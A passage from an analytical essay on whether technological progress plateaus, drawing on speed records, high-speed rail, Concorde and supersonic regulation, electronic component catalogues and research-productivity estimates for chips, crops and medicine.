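| Any car (ThrustSSC) | 1,228 km/h (763 mph) | 15 October 1997, Black Rock Desert, Nevada | A dry lake bed cleared of stones; two fighter-jet engines; metal wheels without tyres |
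| Hydrogen piston-engine car (JCB Hydromax) | 654 km/h (406 mph) | 11 August 2026, Bonneville Salt Flats, Utah | A 16 km straight on salt; engines at ten times their standard output; two braking parachutes |
| Production car, one direction (Yangwang U9 Xtreme) | 503 km/h (313 mph) | 1 November 2026, E11 highway, Abu Dhabi | 10 km of road closed for two days of tests, swept and inspected; preheated or precooled battery and motors |
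| Any car in 1937 (Thunderbolt) | 501 km/h (311 mph) | 19 November 1937, Bonneville | A salt flat; two 36.7-litre aircraft engines |
| Train on wheels (V150) | 574.8 km/h (357 mph) | 3 April 2007, eastern France | A new line not yet open; a shortened train; larger wheels; higher voltage; a tighter overhead wire |
| Magnetically levitated train (L0 Series) | 603 km/h (375 mph) | 21 April 2015, Yamanashi, Japan | A purpose-built test line of about 43 km |
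| Crewed jet aircraft (SR-71) | 3,530 km/h (2,193 mph) | 28 July 1976, California | Flight at about 24 km altitude; special fuel; pressure suits |
| Crewed rocket aircraft (X-15) | 7,274 km/h (4,520 mph) | 3 October 1967, Nevada and California | Release from a bomber in flight; extra fuel tanks; a heat-resistant coating; landing on a dry lake bed |

Only Thunderbolt's record has since fallen. Uncrewed test sleds have gone faster than the Japanese train, but on short tracks and without passengers.

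The rules require some of these arrangements. The outright land speed record is the average of two runs in opposite directions within an hour, which cancels most of the effect of wind and slope. The Yangwang's two Guinness titles are for a run in one direction, as Bird (2026) notes in *Yangwang U9 Extreme goes ludicrous speed*. Kunde also questions the term "production car", since Yangwang plans only 30 and had not yet put the car on sale.

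Faster cars also need longer tracks. A car that brakes steadily at half the acceleration of gravity stops from 60 mph in 73 metres, from 300 mph in 1.8 km and from 763 mph in 11.9 km, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. Drag and parachutes shorten the stopping distance at high speed, but the car also needs room to accelerate, and few places have enough flat, firm and empty ground.

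As land speed records rose, the attempts moved from public roads to beaches, and then to salt flats and dry lake beds. Drivers set the first records on roads near Paris in 1898 and 1899, and the last on a public road in 1924, at 146 mph. Over the next decade the record moved between British beaches and Daytona Beach in Florida. In 1935 Malcolm Campbell reached 277 mph at Daytona and, six months later, 301 mph at the Bonneville Salt Flats in Utah. Every record from then until 1970 was set at Bonneville, except the one his son Donald set at Lake Eyre in Australia. The three most recent were set in the Black Rock Desert in Nevada.

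Drivers had raced at Bonneville since 1914, according to ABC News' *Driver who broke the sound barrier attempts another land speed record* (2026), but the record did not move there for another 21 years. This delay suggests that record-seekers could do without salt flats at 200 mph and found them much more useful at 300, so these moves may reflect need more than preference. Travel costs may explain part of the delay, since many of the record-seekers were British, but it is still fair evidence for claim B at the frontier of land speed.

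Besides its length, Bonneville has water beneath the salt that, according to ABC News, cools the tyres, which heat up quickly at such speeds. In Abu Dhabi, helpers checked every metre of the swept road for bits of wire from the sweepers' brushes, which would hardly matter at everyday speeds but could have damaged the tyres.

The 2007 rail record involved a condition of this kind that engineers can calculate. A French high-speed train, or TGV, collects electricity through an arm that presses against an overhead wire and sends a wave along it. If the train catches up with the wave, the wire bends sharply and contact becomes unreliable. The wave's speed is:

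wave speed = √(tension / mass per metre of wire)

For the record run at 574.8 km/h, engineers raised the tension in the overhead wire from 25 to 40 kilonewtons, which increased the speed of waves in the wire from about 480 to 610 km/h. At the usual tension, the train would have outrun the waves. Ordinary runs at 320 km/h are well below 480 km/h, so the usual tension is enough.

The engineers changed much of the train and line as well. Alstom, which built the train, reports that it had two power cars, three double-decker coaches and an output of 19.6 megawatts. That is a little over twice the continuous power of a 12-car TGV Atlantique, which runs at 300 km/h. By the cube rule, a given train would need seven times as much power against drag at 574.8 km/h as at 300. Shortening the train helped make up the difference, since air also drags along a train's sides.

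The V150 train had larger wheels, which let its motors turn more slowly at a given speed and kept them from overheating, according to ABC News' *Fastest Train in the World Hits France* (2007). Engineers also raised the supply voltage from 25 to 31 kilovolts and banked the curves more steeply. *574.8 km/h V150 Eclipses the 1990 World Record* adds that they lowered the track's stone ballast to reduce the danger of flying stones and installed capacitors to keep the voltage steady.

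Alstom puts the work at 14 months and 100,000 hours. The previous record, from 1990, was 515.3 km/h, so the team spent about 1,700 hours for each km/h gained. This figure would be useful evidence on claim A if there were a matching one for the 1990 record. Without one, we can't tell whether each km/h took more work than before.

Aircraft avoid much of the drag by flying higher. At about 24 km, the air is only about 3.6 percent as dense as at sea level, so it pressed on the SR-71 at 2,193 mph about as hard as it would at 415 mph near the ground. High altitude is a specialised condition in that engines and crews need special equipment there, but thin air is available above every country, whereas a land speed record car needs one of a few deserts.

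### Three plateaus and a fourth

AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) describes three plateaus in the land speed record, lasting 12 years from 1909, 24 from 1939 and 27 from 1970. The researchers identified them by eye, without a statistical test. The record still rose slightly during the two longer plateaus, when John Cobb raised it by about 7 percent in 1947 and Richard Noble by about 2 percent in 1983.

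The plateau that began in 1909 ended in 1922, when Kenelm Lee Guinness reached 134 mph in a Sunbeam with an 18.3-litre aircraft engine. The First World War had interrupted racing but also led to much more powerful engines, and cars with aircraft engines took the record to 370 mph by 1939. The plateau is partly a product of record-keeping. American drivers reported 141 mph in 1911 and 156 mph in 1920 at Daytona, but European authorities did not accept these one-way runs.

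Jet engines ended the plateau that began in 1939. In 1963 Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in Spirit of America, a three-wheeled car with an engine from an old fighter. By November 1965 he had reached 601 mph in a later jet car. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* puts the rate of progress at 1.8 mph a year just before the early jet cars began beating one another's records and 164 mph a year just after.

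Jets helped so much because they freed cars from relying on grip for thrust. In a wheel-driven car, the tyres must push against the ground hard enough to overcome drag. *JCB Hydromax hits 368mph at Bonneville* (Dobie, 2026) gives the car's weight as around 2.5 tonnes. If all of Hydromax's 1,600 hp reached the salt at 406 mph, the push would be about 27 percent of that weight. Drag grows with the square of speed, so at 763 mph the same car would need a push of about 95 percent of its weight, and more still because the drag coefficient, C, rises near the speed of sound. Tyres cannot grip salt that well, and a wing that pressed them down harder would add drag. A jet pushes against the air instead, so the wheels need only carry and steer the car.

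This counts against a simple version of claim B, because the new jet design removed a condition that had become hard to meet. It still needed a long, flat surface.

Rules also affected this plateau. The body that governs car records required the engine to drive the wheels, so it did not at first recognise Breedlove's 1963 run in a jet-powered car. In December 1964 it agreed with the motorcycle authorities to recognise the fastest vehicle on wheels, whether or not the engine drove them. Jet engines had powered fighters since the 1940s, so part of the 24-year wait was for someone to put one in a car and for officials to recognise the record.

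ThrustSSC ended the plateau that began in 1970. Noble's team gave the car two jet engines and designed it to pass the speed of sound. Andy Green, a fighter pilot, drove it at 714 mph in September 1997 and 763 mph three weeks later. Engines of this type had entered service in the 1960s, but the team still had to work out how to keep a car stable and on the ground at supersonic speed, which may explain much of the delay.

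Nobody has beaten ThrustSSC since. That makes a fourth plateau of 29 years, already longer than any of the others.

### Who pays for a record

A plateau can last because the next step is too hard or because nobody funds an attempt, and the list of records doesn't show which. The British Bloodhound team aimed to beat ThrustSSC's record. Its car reached 628 mph in South Africa in 2019, close to the 1983 record, but the team then lacked the money to continue. At least part of the current plateau is therefore due to a lack of funding.

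Hydrogen cars show more clearly that a low record in a little-contested category is poor evidence of a technical limit. According to Kovac, the record for hydrogen combustion engines was only 185.5 mph before Hydromax broke it, although other cars had passed 400 mph more than 60 years earlier. The hydrogen record more than doubled once a company had a reason to pay for an attempt. JCB, which makes construction machinery, has invested over $134 million in hydrogen engines, and ABC News reports that its chair called a land speed project "the perfect way to prove it".

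Publicity also motivated other attempts. Alstom hoped the 2007 rail record would bring it more international customers, according to DW's *TGV Breaks Record* (2007). Abu Dhabi's investment office, tourism department and transport authority all helped with the Yangwang run, according to Ata's *World's fastest production car makes history in Abu Dhabi* (2026). However, Chilton reports that Ferrari and Lamborghini have given up chasing top speed. If every maker did the same, the production-car record would level off even if engineers could build faster cars.

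Records are also too few to estimate a trend confidently. Only three outright land speed records have followed the 1970 record, and the same car set two of them within a month. Since a new record must beat the old one by at least 1 percent, smaller gains don't appear.

A list of successes also leaves out failed attempts. Shortly before the Abu Dhabi run, another U9 Xtreme crashed on a closed track in China while testing for the record attempt. A cockpit display reportedly read 446 km/h just before the impact, well below the record, and the driver escaped serious injury. Yangwang had not explained the cause, as Kunde notes, so the crash does not establish that the car needed more exact conditions than the track provided. It does mean that one successful run is weak evidence that a car can reach its record speed reliably.

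### Record speeds that became ordinary

A better test of claim B is to compare the conditions needed to reach the same speed at different times. In 1937 George Eyston needed Thunderbolt's two huge aircraft engines and the Bonneville salt flats to average 311 mph. In 2026 the Yangwang reached 313 mph on a highway that normally carries traffic. The comparison favours the newer car, which ran in only one direction on a closed and carefully cleaned road, but it used road tyres and did not need a salt flat.

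The Yangwang also broke its own record on a less specialised surface. It set its 2025 record of 496 km/h at a test track in Papenburg, Germany, and then beat it on a public road whose bumps required changes to the suspension. The new record is more than twice as fast as the last outright land speed record set on a public road, 146 mph in 1924. Roads are much better now, so the car accounts for only part of the gain. Even so, many production cars can now reach 146 mph, which was once the limit for the best car on a road.

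Some everyday cars can now reach speeds that once took a racing car and a beach. In 1906 Fred Marriott set a record of 128 mph in a steam-powered racing car on Daytona Beach. *This is NOT the worst LLM you'll ever use* describes a 130 mph car that its owner uses for commuting and school runs.

Rail offers the clearest case, because passengers now travel at what was once a record speed. Alstom lists French records of 320 km/h in 1955, 380 in 1981 and 515.3 in 1990. A locomotive set the 1955 record on a special run, and TGVs on newer lines now carry passengers at up to 320 km/h. Engineers made this possible partly by building lines with gentle curves and suitable overhead wires, so conditions once special to a single run became a permanent part of the railway. These lines are specialised and expensive, but anyone with a ticket can travel on them.

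Some record speeds have never become routine. More than 60 years after cars first averaged over 400 mph, nobody drives at that speed outside record attempts, and no airline flies at the SR-71's speed. Supersonic flight did reach passengers for a time. The rocket-powered X-1 passed the speed of sound in 1947 after release from a bomber, and Concorde carried paying passengers at about twice that speed from 1976 to 2003.

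## Speeds in everyday transport service

A speed record needs only one run by one machine, but passenger services are limited to speeds that operators can offer every day at a fare enough people will pay. The transport geographer Jean-Paul Rodrigue calls this operational speed, which is the speed vehicles can maintain across a network and within its rules.

Rodrigue's *Development of Operational Speed for Major Transport Modes, 1750-2020* describes a pattern that many modes of transport share. Speed rises quickly while the mode is new, as engineers solve the main technical problems and the network expands. It then levels off until the mode dies out, as stagecoaches and ocean liners did, or until a new technology raises speeds again, as jet engines did for aircraft. Once speed has levelled off, operators concentrate on efficiency, especially energy use.

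Airliners fit this pattern well. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* describes how cruising speed doubled with the DC-3 of the 1930s and almost doubled again with the piston-engined airliners built after the Second World War. The first jet airliner, the Comet, added nearly 50 percent and passed 500 mph. The fastest airliners now cruise at about 570 mph (917 km/h), or 85 percent of the speed of sound. That figure had barely changed in 45 years when AVweb's article appeared. According to Boeing's *Design Highlights*, the 777, 787 and 747-8 all fly at virtually the same speed.

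Many of the reasons for these plateaus have little to do with engines. *Speed Improvement Potential by Transport Mode*, also by Rodrigue, notes that most drivers could not safely handle more than 120 km/h on a highway. Much faster freight trains would need bridges in place of level crossings. On short flights, airport congestion matters more than cruising speed, and airlines now schedule longer flight times than in earlier decades. Many container ships have slowed to save fuel.

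### What each increase in speed costs

In 1950 the engineers Giuseppe Gabrielli and Theodore von Kármán compared the price of speed across ships, trains, cars and aircraft. Ingenia's *What Price Speed* (2005), an article by four railway researchers at Imperial College London, explains their measure, which they called specific tractive force:

E = P / (W × V)

P is the vehicle's power, W its weight and V its speed. Power divided by speed is the force driving the vehicle, so E is that force as a fraction of the vehicle's weight, and a lower E is better. If E is 0.05, the force is 5 percent of the weight, and moving the vehicle one kilometre takes as much energy as lifting it 50 metres.

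Gabrielli and von Kármán plotted E against maximum speed for many vehicles, with logarithmic scales on both axes. E was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01 for ships, between 0.01 and 0.1 for land vehicles, and above 0.1 for aircraft. Nearly all the vehicles lay above a straight line with a gradient of 1. On logarithmic scales, this means that the lowest E achieved was proportional to speed. Along this line, doubling the speed doubled the energy needed to move each tonne one kilometre.

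That penalty is smaller than the one for a single car, whose air drag quadruples when its speed doubles. The line compares the best vehicle at each speed, and people who want to go much faster can switch to a different kind of vehicle.

Only trains fell below the line. Most of a train's resistance comes from its front, so each extra coach adds a lot of weight but little drag.

Gabrielli and von Kármán saw transport as a balance between its cost and the value of the time that people and goods spend in transit. Each equal increase in speed saves less time than the one before. The table shows this for a journey of 5,500 km, roughly the distance from London to New York, by vehicles that lie exactly on the line.

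| Speed | Journey time | Time saved by the last doubling | Energy per tonne (250 km/h = 1) | Extra energy per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 km/h | 22 hours | – | 1 | – |
| 500 km/h | 11 hours | 11 hours | 2 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 km/h | 5.5 hours | 5.5 hours | 4 | 0.36 |
| 2,000 km/h | 2.75 hours | 2.75 hours | 8 | 1.45 |

Each time speed doubles, saving an hour takes four times as much energy as before. This is an example of claim A (rising cost), in which energy is the input and each hour saved is an equal step. It also suggests why passengers might stop paying for more speed long before engineers run out of ways to provide it.

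The limit itself has moved since 1950. The Imperial College researchers added modern vehicles to the chart and found that after 55 years the best ones at sea, on land and in the air had all passed the old line. One of their examples is the Boeing 747-400ER, which they credit with about 78 megawatts of power at cruise and a maximum cruising speed of about 1,020 km/h, or 283 metres per second. Its maximum take-off mass is 412,770 kg, which gives a weight of about 4.05 million newtons:

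E = 78,000,000 / (4,050,000 × 283) = 0.068

At the more usual cruising speed of 917 km/h, the same power would give an E of 0.076. This figure is slightly too low because it uses the take-off weight, and the aircraft has burned some of its fuel by the time it cruises. Even so, the result is clearly better than the values of 0.1 or more for aircraft before 1950.

The comparison covers 1950 to 2004, and airliners were still getting faster in the first part of that period, so it can't show by itself how much of the gain came after speed levelled off. But AVweb notes that fuel efficiency improved during the 45 years when speed hardly changed. As with the density and cost of chips, one measure levelled off while another that buyers cared about more kept improving.

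### Concorde

Concorde was the main exception to the plateau in airliner speed. It entered commercial service on 21 January 1976 and crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, according to EBSCO's *Concorde Flies Passengers at Supersonic Speeds*. National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde. It's (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) reports that this was half the usual time between New York and London. Concorde used ordinary airports but needed several conditions that slower airliners did not.

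Concorde needed a lot of fuel. Wikipedia's *Supersonic transport* explains that wings at supersonic speeds produce only about half as much lift for a given drag, so the engines must supply about twice the thrust. The essay *The Supersonic Conundrum* gives Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio at cruise as 7.14. In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag, so E is 1/7.14, or 0.14, about twice the figure for the 747.

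Concorde also flew about 2.3 times as fast as a 747, so on these cruise figures it did no worse than the 747 relative to a line on which E rises in proportion to speed. But Ingenia places it some way above the 1950 line. The difference may arise because the 1950 comparison used installed power, which in Concorde had to be enough for take-off and for accelerating past the speed of sound.

Concorde compares worse on fuel per passenger than on E. SBS's *What ever happened to the promise of supersonic flight?* reports that Concorde burned 94 tonnes to cross the Atlantic, enough for three crossings by a modern Boeing 787. Even with 130 passengers, that is about 720 kg each. A 787 with 250 seats would need about 125 kg per seat. Much of this gap does not show up in E because E divides by total weight, and fuel made up about half of Concorde's take-off weight.

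Concorde also needed routes over water. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that merge and reach the ground as a loud crack, the sonic boom. Test flights in the 1960s and 1970s caused a public backlash, according to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), a proposal from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In 1973 the FAA banned civil flights above Mach 1 over the United States because researchers could not identify an acceptable level of boom. In 1978 it extended the restriction to offshore flights whose booms reached the coast. Concorde flew to Texas, but it had to stay below the speed of sound over land, and SBS reports that those flights never made a profit.

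Finally, Concorde needed customers. According to Museums Victoria, 16 airlines once held options to buy it. Almost all withdrew before it entered service, as production costs rose and the oil crisis of the early 1970s made fuel much more expensive. Manufacturers built only 20, including six for development, and only British Airways and Air France flew it commercially.

Wikipedia describes Concorde as profitable in a niche market. That can only mean that it made a profit over its running costs, because the British and French governments had paid for its development. Fares were higher than first class on ordinary jets, which limited the market to a few busy routes between rich cities. After a fatal crash in 2000 and the slump in air travel that followed the September 2001 attacks, British Airways and Air France could no longer justify maintaining such a small fleet, and they retired it in 2003.

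Concorde still reached Mach 2 on its final flight, so the service did not end because of a physical limit on speed. But physics did determine how much fuel the aircraft burned and how loud its sonic boom was, and passengers and lawmakers responded to both. The essay *Concorde* argues that the aircraft was an engineering failure as well as a commercial one, and the fuel figures give that view some support. Even so, the same aircraft could have flown many more routes if oil had been cheaper and the public had tolerated sonic booms.

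Concorde is good evidence for claim B (narrowing) at the highest passenger speeds, because it could fly at full speed only over the sea, whereas a 747 could do so over any country.

### Supersonic flight in 2025 and 2026

The legal condition may soon become less strict. On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025), instructing the FAA to repeal the 1973 ban. The FAA's 2026 proposal would replace that speed limit with a noise limit. A boom could raise the air pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Operators would have to show that they can meet the limit, and then follow any conditions the FAA attaches.

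The FAA expects the first operators to use a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air than in cold air, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends into the warmer air near the ground. If the aircraft flies slowly enough, the wave turns back before it reaches the ground. In still air, this works only if the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level.

That restriction limits an aircraft at 10,000 metres to roughly Mach 1.14. Sound travels at about 340 metres per second at 15°C and about 299 at −50°C, the temperature Ingenia gives for that altitude, and the maximum Mach number is the ratio of the two speeds, 340/299. On a 4,000 km flight across the United States, flying at this speed would save a little over an hour compared with an ordinary airliner.

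Mach cutoff also depends on the weather. An operator must calculate the permitted speed from the temperature, wind and terrain along the route, and allow for errors in the forecast. Boom Supersonic, an American company that plans to build a supersonic airliner, demonstrated the technique in February 2025, and NASA had done so earlier. According to Wikipedia, there is also an economic problem, because an aircraft flying just above the speed of sound needs about twice the thrust but gains little speed.

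Mach cutoff would remove one of Concorde's conditions, the need for open water, but it would require a much lower speed and add a dependence on the weather. A better solution would be an aircraft whose shape keeps its shock waves from merging. NASA built the X-59 to test this idea, and it reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet on 12 June 2026, according to Aviation Week's *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 'Mission Conditions'* (2026). Ryan's *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (2026) reports that the aircraft was moving towards noise tests by late November.

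The FAA's proposal would not yet allow quiet booms of this kind above 0.11 pounds per square foot, because the agency wants more research first. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for air transport, does not expect to finish its own standard for them until 2031. The FAA also has yet to set noise limits for take-off and landing, and it does not expect this rule alone to lead manufacturers to apply for approval of a new airliner.

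Public comments on the proposal closed on 17 August 2026, and the rule was still pending later that month, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The existing rules require companies to get special permission for each test programme. The FAA granted this permission to the aircraft developer Hermeus in April, as it announced in *Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1* (2026).

Commercial supersonic service is still some way off. Boom Supersonic began ground tests of its engine core in November (Ryan, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*, 2026). The company had aimed to have its Overture airliner ready in 2029, but the head of United Airlines said "it's going to take longer" (EconoTimes, *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target*, 2026).

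### Special conditions that became ordinary

Concorde's supporters could not create airspace where sonic booms did no harm. But people can build many other special conditions, as they did with roads, rails and runways, and this is a serious objection to claim B.

High-speed rail is a good test because its requirements are strict. The sideways force on passengers in a curve grows with the square of speed. If the track is banked equally, a curve taken at 350 km/h therefore needs a radius of more than 7 km to feel the same as a curve with a 600-metre radius taken at 100 km/h. Such a line can't bend around hills and towns, so it needs many tunnels and viaducts. It also needs bridges wherever it meets a road.

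Japan opened the first high-speed railway line in 1964. It ran 515 km between Tokyo and Osaka, and its trains reached 210 km/h. China opened its first 350 km/h line, about 120 km long, between Beijing and Tianjin in 2008. By the end of 2024, China had about 48,000 km of high-speed line, or about 30 percent of its railway network, mostly for speeds of 200 to 350 km/h. Ingenia notes that high-speed trains in Japan and western Europe compete with aircraft on journeys of up to three or four hours.

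"Narrower" in claim B can therefore mean that conditions are stricter, with straighter and smoother track required, or that they are rarer, with fewer places providing them. High-speed rail needs much stricter conditions than the steam trains of 1950 did, but those conditions have become more common every decade since 1964. A passenger in China can now travel at 300 km/h between hundreds of cities.

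Infrastructure has also raised everyday road speeds. Rodrigue links the American interstate highways, which have no crossings or traffic lights, to a notable rise in average speeds nationwide. Drivers limit further gains, and Rodrigue thinks only automated vehicles could remove that limit.

This reply to claim B works only where enough people travel to repay construction costs. A new kind of track is especially hard to spread, because trains that need it can't continue onto the old network. French high-speed trains can run on ordinary lines at lower speeds, so each new section of fast line was useful as soon as it opened. Magnetically levitated trains can't use ordinary lines at all. Shanghai has had one since the early 2000s, and it has carried passengers at up to 431 km/h, but its line is still only 30 km long.

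Infrastructure also affects claim C, that the gap grows between the best performance and performance in ordinary use. The table compares record speeds with speeds in normal service.

| Mode and period | Record | Normal service | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on wheels, 1950s | 320 km/h | about 100 km/h | 3.2 |
| Trains on wheels, since 2007 | 575 km/h | 320–350 km/h | 1.6–1.8 |
| Cars, 1965 | 967 km/h | about 110 km/h | 9 |
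| Cars, since 1997 | 1,228 km/h | about 110 km/h | 11 |
| Jet aircraft, 1976–2003 | 3,530 km/h | 2,124 km/h (Concorde) | 1.7 |
| Jet aircraft, since 2003 | 3,530 km/h | 917 km/h | 3.8 |

The figure for cars in service is a typical highway speed limit. The first rail ratio is probably too high, because its service speed of 100 km/h is Ingenia's figure for a transcontinental steam train, and some expresses were faster. Even an express at 150 km/h would give a ratio of 2.1, so the gap between record and service speeds has very likely narrowed for rail. The gap has widened for cars because records kept rising while speed limits stayed about the same. For aircraft, it more than doubled in 2003 without a new record, because the only supersonic service had closed.

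## Studies of many technologies and of the research behind them

The speed records and Concorde are famous partly because their histories are dramatic, so they can't show how often technologies stall. Larger samples are better evidence, although someone still has to choose what to include.

### How often progress stops

AI Impacts examined eleven long series of performance figures, including the fuel efficiency of farm tractors, the longest bridge span, the tallest structure and the brightest artificial light. It found 23 periods of progress, lasting 5 to 78 years and averaging 20, and 18 plateaus, lasting 5 to 53 years and averaging 21. The plateaus made up about 45 percent of the total time.

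These counts are rough, because AI Impacts found all the plateaus by eye, as with the land speed record. The total of 18 also appears to include two periods when particle accelerator energy kept rising, but more slowly.

In at least 14 of the 18 plateaus, progress resumed before the data ended, sometimes after decades. The record bridge span stalled in 1937 for 45 years, and the record height of structures stalled in 1963 for 46. A plateau could also follow rapid progress. Lasers raised the record for light intensity by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, and the record then did not rise for 19 years.

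The choice of series probably makes plateaus look more common than they are. Some series come from a 1981 book by Sahal. The rest come from AI Impacts' search for sudden jumps in progress, which will tend to find histories with flat stretches between the jumps.

The series do not include the cost of each gain or the conditions it needed, so they are weak evidence for claim A (rising cost) and no evidence for claim B (narrowing). AI Impacts suggests several causes of plateaus besides technical difficulty, such as the Second World War moving researchers to other work and cheap fuel giving tractor makers less reason to reduce fuel use.

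### Steps in place of a single S-curve

In the usual S-curve account, a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and ends up better. In *The S-Curve of Technological Evolution* (2004), the marketing scholars Sood and Tellis examined performance data on 23 technologies. Their published study of 2005 covered 14 technologies from four markets. According to M'Hamdi and Jeong's summary, the study found that performance rose in steps, with little improvement between them, rather than along a single S-curve.

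A technology whose performance has stalled between two improvements looks the same as one that has reached its limit, so a firm that abandons it at the first plateau may do so just before it improves.

### The gap between the best component and the typical one

The evidence on claim C (widening gap) has so far come from transport, where the gap widened for cars and narrowed for trains. M'Hamdi and Jeong's 1.74 million records of electronic components provide a much larger sample.

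Their frontier for each attribute is the best threshold so far for the top 1 percent of a year's products, so it can rise or stay level but never fall. They reversed the scale for attributes where less is better, such as leakage current. They used only years with at least 40 usable records, and only attributes with at least eight such years.

Few products come close to this frontier. Across the 29 hand-picked attributes, a median of 1.46 percent of records reach at least three quarters of the frontier value, and only 4.35 percent reach at least half.

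M'Hamdi and Jeong used a larger set of 204 attributes to test whether the gap was growing. Between the start and end of each series, the lead ratio, here based on the best 5 percent of products, rose in 179 cases, fell in 24 and stayed the same in one. In the median series, it grew by a factor of about 2.4. If the best products had started out three times as good as the typical product, they would have ended up about seven times as good.

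This is the broadest evidence for claim C, but the definition of the frontier may exaggerate the trend. The invented figures below show how.

| Year | Threshold for that year's best parts | Frontier (best threshold so far) | Median part | Frontier ÷ median | That year's best ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 | 50 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 120 | 150 | 40 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

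In year 3, the new parts are all worse. The gap between that year's best and typical parts has not changed, but the ratio rises because the frontier stays at its old value. M'Hamdi and Jeong also left out attributes that had changed by less than a factor of about 1.4, and some of those may have had stable gaps.

The gap between the best products and the rest can also widen because makers add modest products. Field-programmable gate arrays are chips that customers can rewire, and one measure of their capacity is the number of logic cells. In nine years when the frontier for logic cells did not move, the median among the lower three quarters of products fell by about 36 percent on average. It fell because makers had added many smaller chips, not because the best chips had become harder to reach.

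The records are also catalogue listings, so each counts once whether the part sells ten units or ten million. The gap in use is smaller than the gap in the catalogue if customers mostly buy the better parts, and larger if they mostly buy basic ones.

None of this tests claim B. M'Hamdi and Jeong examined one attribute at a time and did not check whether the best parts needed a steadier voltage or a narrower temperature range than ordinary ones. They warn that a large difference in specifications may not give an equally large engineering advantage if operating conditions differ. A study could test whether operating conditions narrow as performance improves by tracking the permitted temperature range of the fastest parts from year to year.

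### Why a buyer may not want the best part

M'Hamdi and Jeong suggest that many buyers stay with ordinary parts because switching costs more than it is worth. In the simplest version of their argument, the smallest improvement that justifies a switch is:

smallest worthwhile improvement = (ρ + δ) × C / w

Here w is the yearly value of one unit of improvement, ρ is the rate at which the buyer discounts future benefits, and δ is the rate at which the benefit fades. C is the cost of switching per device, which is the extra price of the better part plus a share of the cost of redesigning the device. That share shrinks as the buyer makes more devices.

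Suppose each 1 percent improvement is worth 50 cents a year per device, ρ and δ add up to 25 percent, the better part costs a dollar more, and the redesign costs $200,000.

| Devices made | Redesign cost per device | Total switching cost per device | Smallest worthwhile improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200 | $201 | 100.5% |
| 10,000 | $20 | $21 | 10.5% |
| 1,000,000 | $0.20 | $1.20 | 0.6% |

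A phone maker would switch parts for almost any gain, while a maker of specialised hospital equipment might sensibly keep a part that is half as good as the best. Typical products can therefore lag far behind the best ones even if the best part works everywhere the old one does. This explanation is plausible, but M'Hamdi and Jeong had no data on prices or sales to test it with.

### Predicting the next advance

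M'Hamdi and Jeong tried to predict, for each attribute and year, whether the frontier would rise by at least 26 percent. A simple model used four facts about the frontier's history, such as its recent change and the time since its last advance. A second model added twenty facts about the products on sale, including how many there were, how they were changing and how manufacturers' shares compared. The researchers trained both models on earlier years and tested them on later ones.

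The extra information made the predictions worse. Each model's score was how often it ranked a case with an advance above a case without one, so guessing would score 50 percent. The second model scored 4 percentage points lower on average, and it did worse in 15 of 19 years. It was also overconfident. When it predicted a 20 to 30 percent chance of an advance, advances followed only 11 percent of the time.

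The twenty facts may have been the wrong ones, since they leave out prices, orders and customers' needs. Some of the early models were also based on very few cases. Still, detailed information about the products on sale did not help to distinguish a pause in advances from their end. The time since the last advance was not a reliable guide either, once M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for slow changes in how often advances occurred.

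### The research effort behind each gain

Performance data alone can't test claim A, which needs a record of inputs. Bloom and colleagues provide one for several fields. They define research productivity as:

research productivity = percentage growth per year ÷ effective number of researchers

They estimate the number of researchers from spending and wages, as they did for chips. If growth stays at 2 percent while the number of researchers doubles, research productivity has halved.

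For crops, growth refers to the average yield per acre on American farms. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. The table uses the broader of two measures of crop research, which covers pest and weed control as well as better seeds. The last column comes from the model Bloom and colleagues fitted to each case.

| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Research needed for the same percentage growth after performance doubles |
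|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 1.15 times as much |
| Corn | 1969–2009 | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold | 23 times |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | up 7.3-fold | down 5.8-fold | 14 times |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | up 2-fold | down 3.8-fold | 13 times |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | 0.5 times |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 11 times |

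Chips had one of the largest falls in research productivity but by far the mildest diminishing returns per doubling. Each doubling of chip density made the next only about 15 percent harder, but there were so many doublings that the increases compounded to a factor of 18. Corn yields doubled only about once, yet this raised the research needed for further growth more than all the doublings of chip density did. Which technology's progress was "running out" faster therefore depends on whether one counts years or doublings.

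DeLong's objection to the chip figures, that later doublings add far more transistors than earlier ones, is much weaker for crops. Yields only doubled, so a given percentage gain added at most about twice as many bushels in 2009 as in 1969. Research productivity for corn still fell about 6-fold when measured in bushels. If only research on better seeds counts, it fell about 26-fold in bushels and 52-fold in percentage growth.

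Cotton is the exception. Its research productivity fell 3.8-fold on the narrow measure but rose when research on pest and weed control was included, so the result can depend heavily on which research one counts.

For medicine, Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved when the death rate from a disease fell. They multiplied the share of deaths that the disease causes, the years of life lost per death, and the percentage fall in its death rate. If a disease causes a quarter of deaths, each shortening a life by ten years, and its death rate falls by 4 percent, the saving is 0.25 × 10 × 0.04 = 0.1 years per person. They measured research effort by counting scientific publications.

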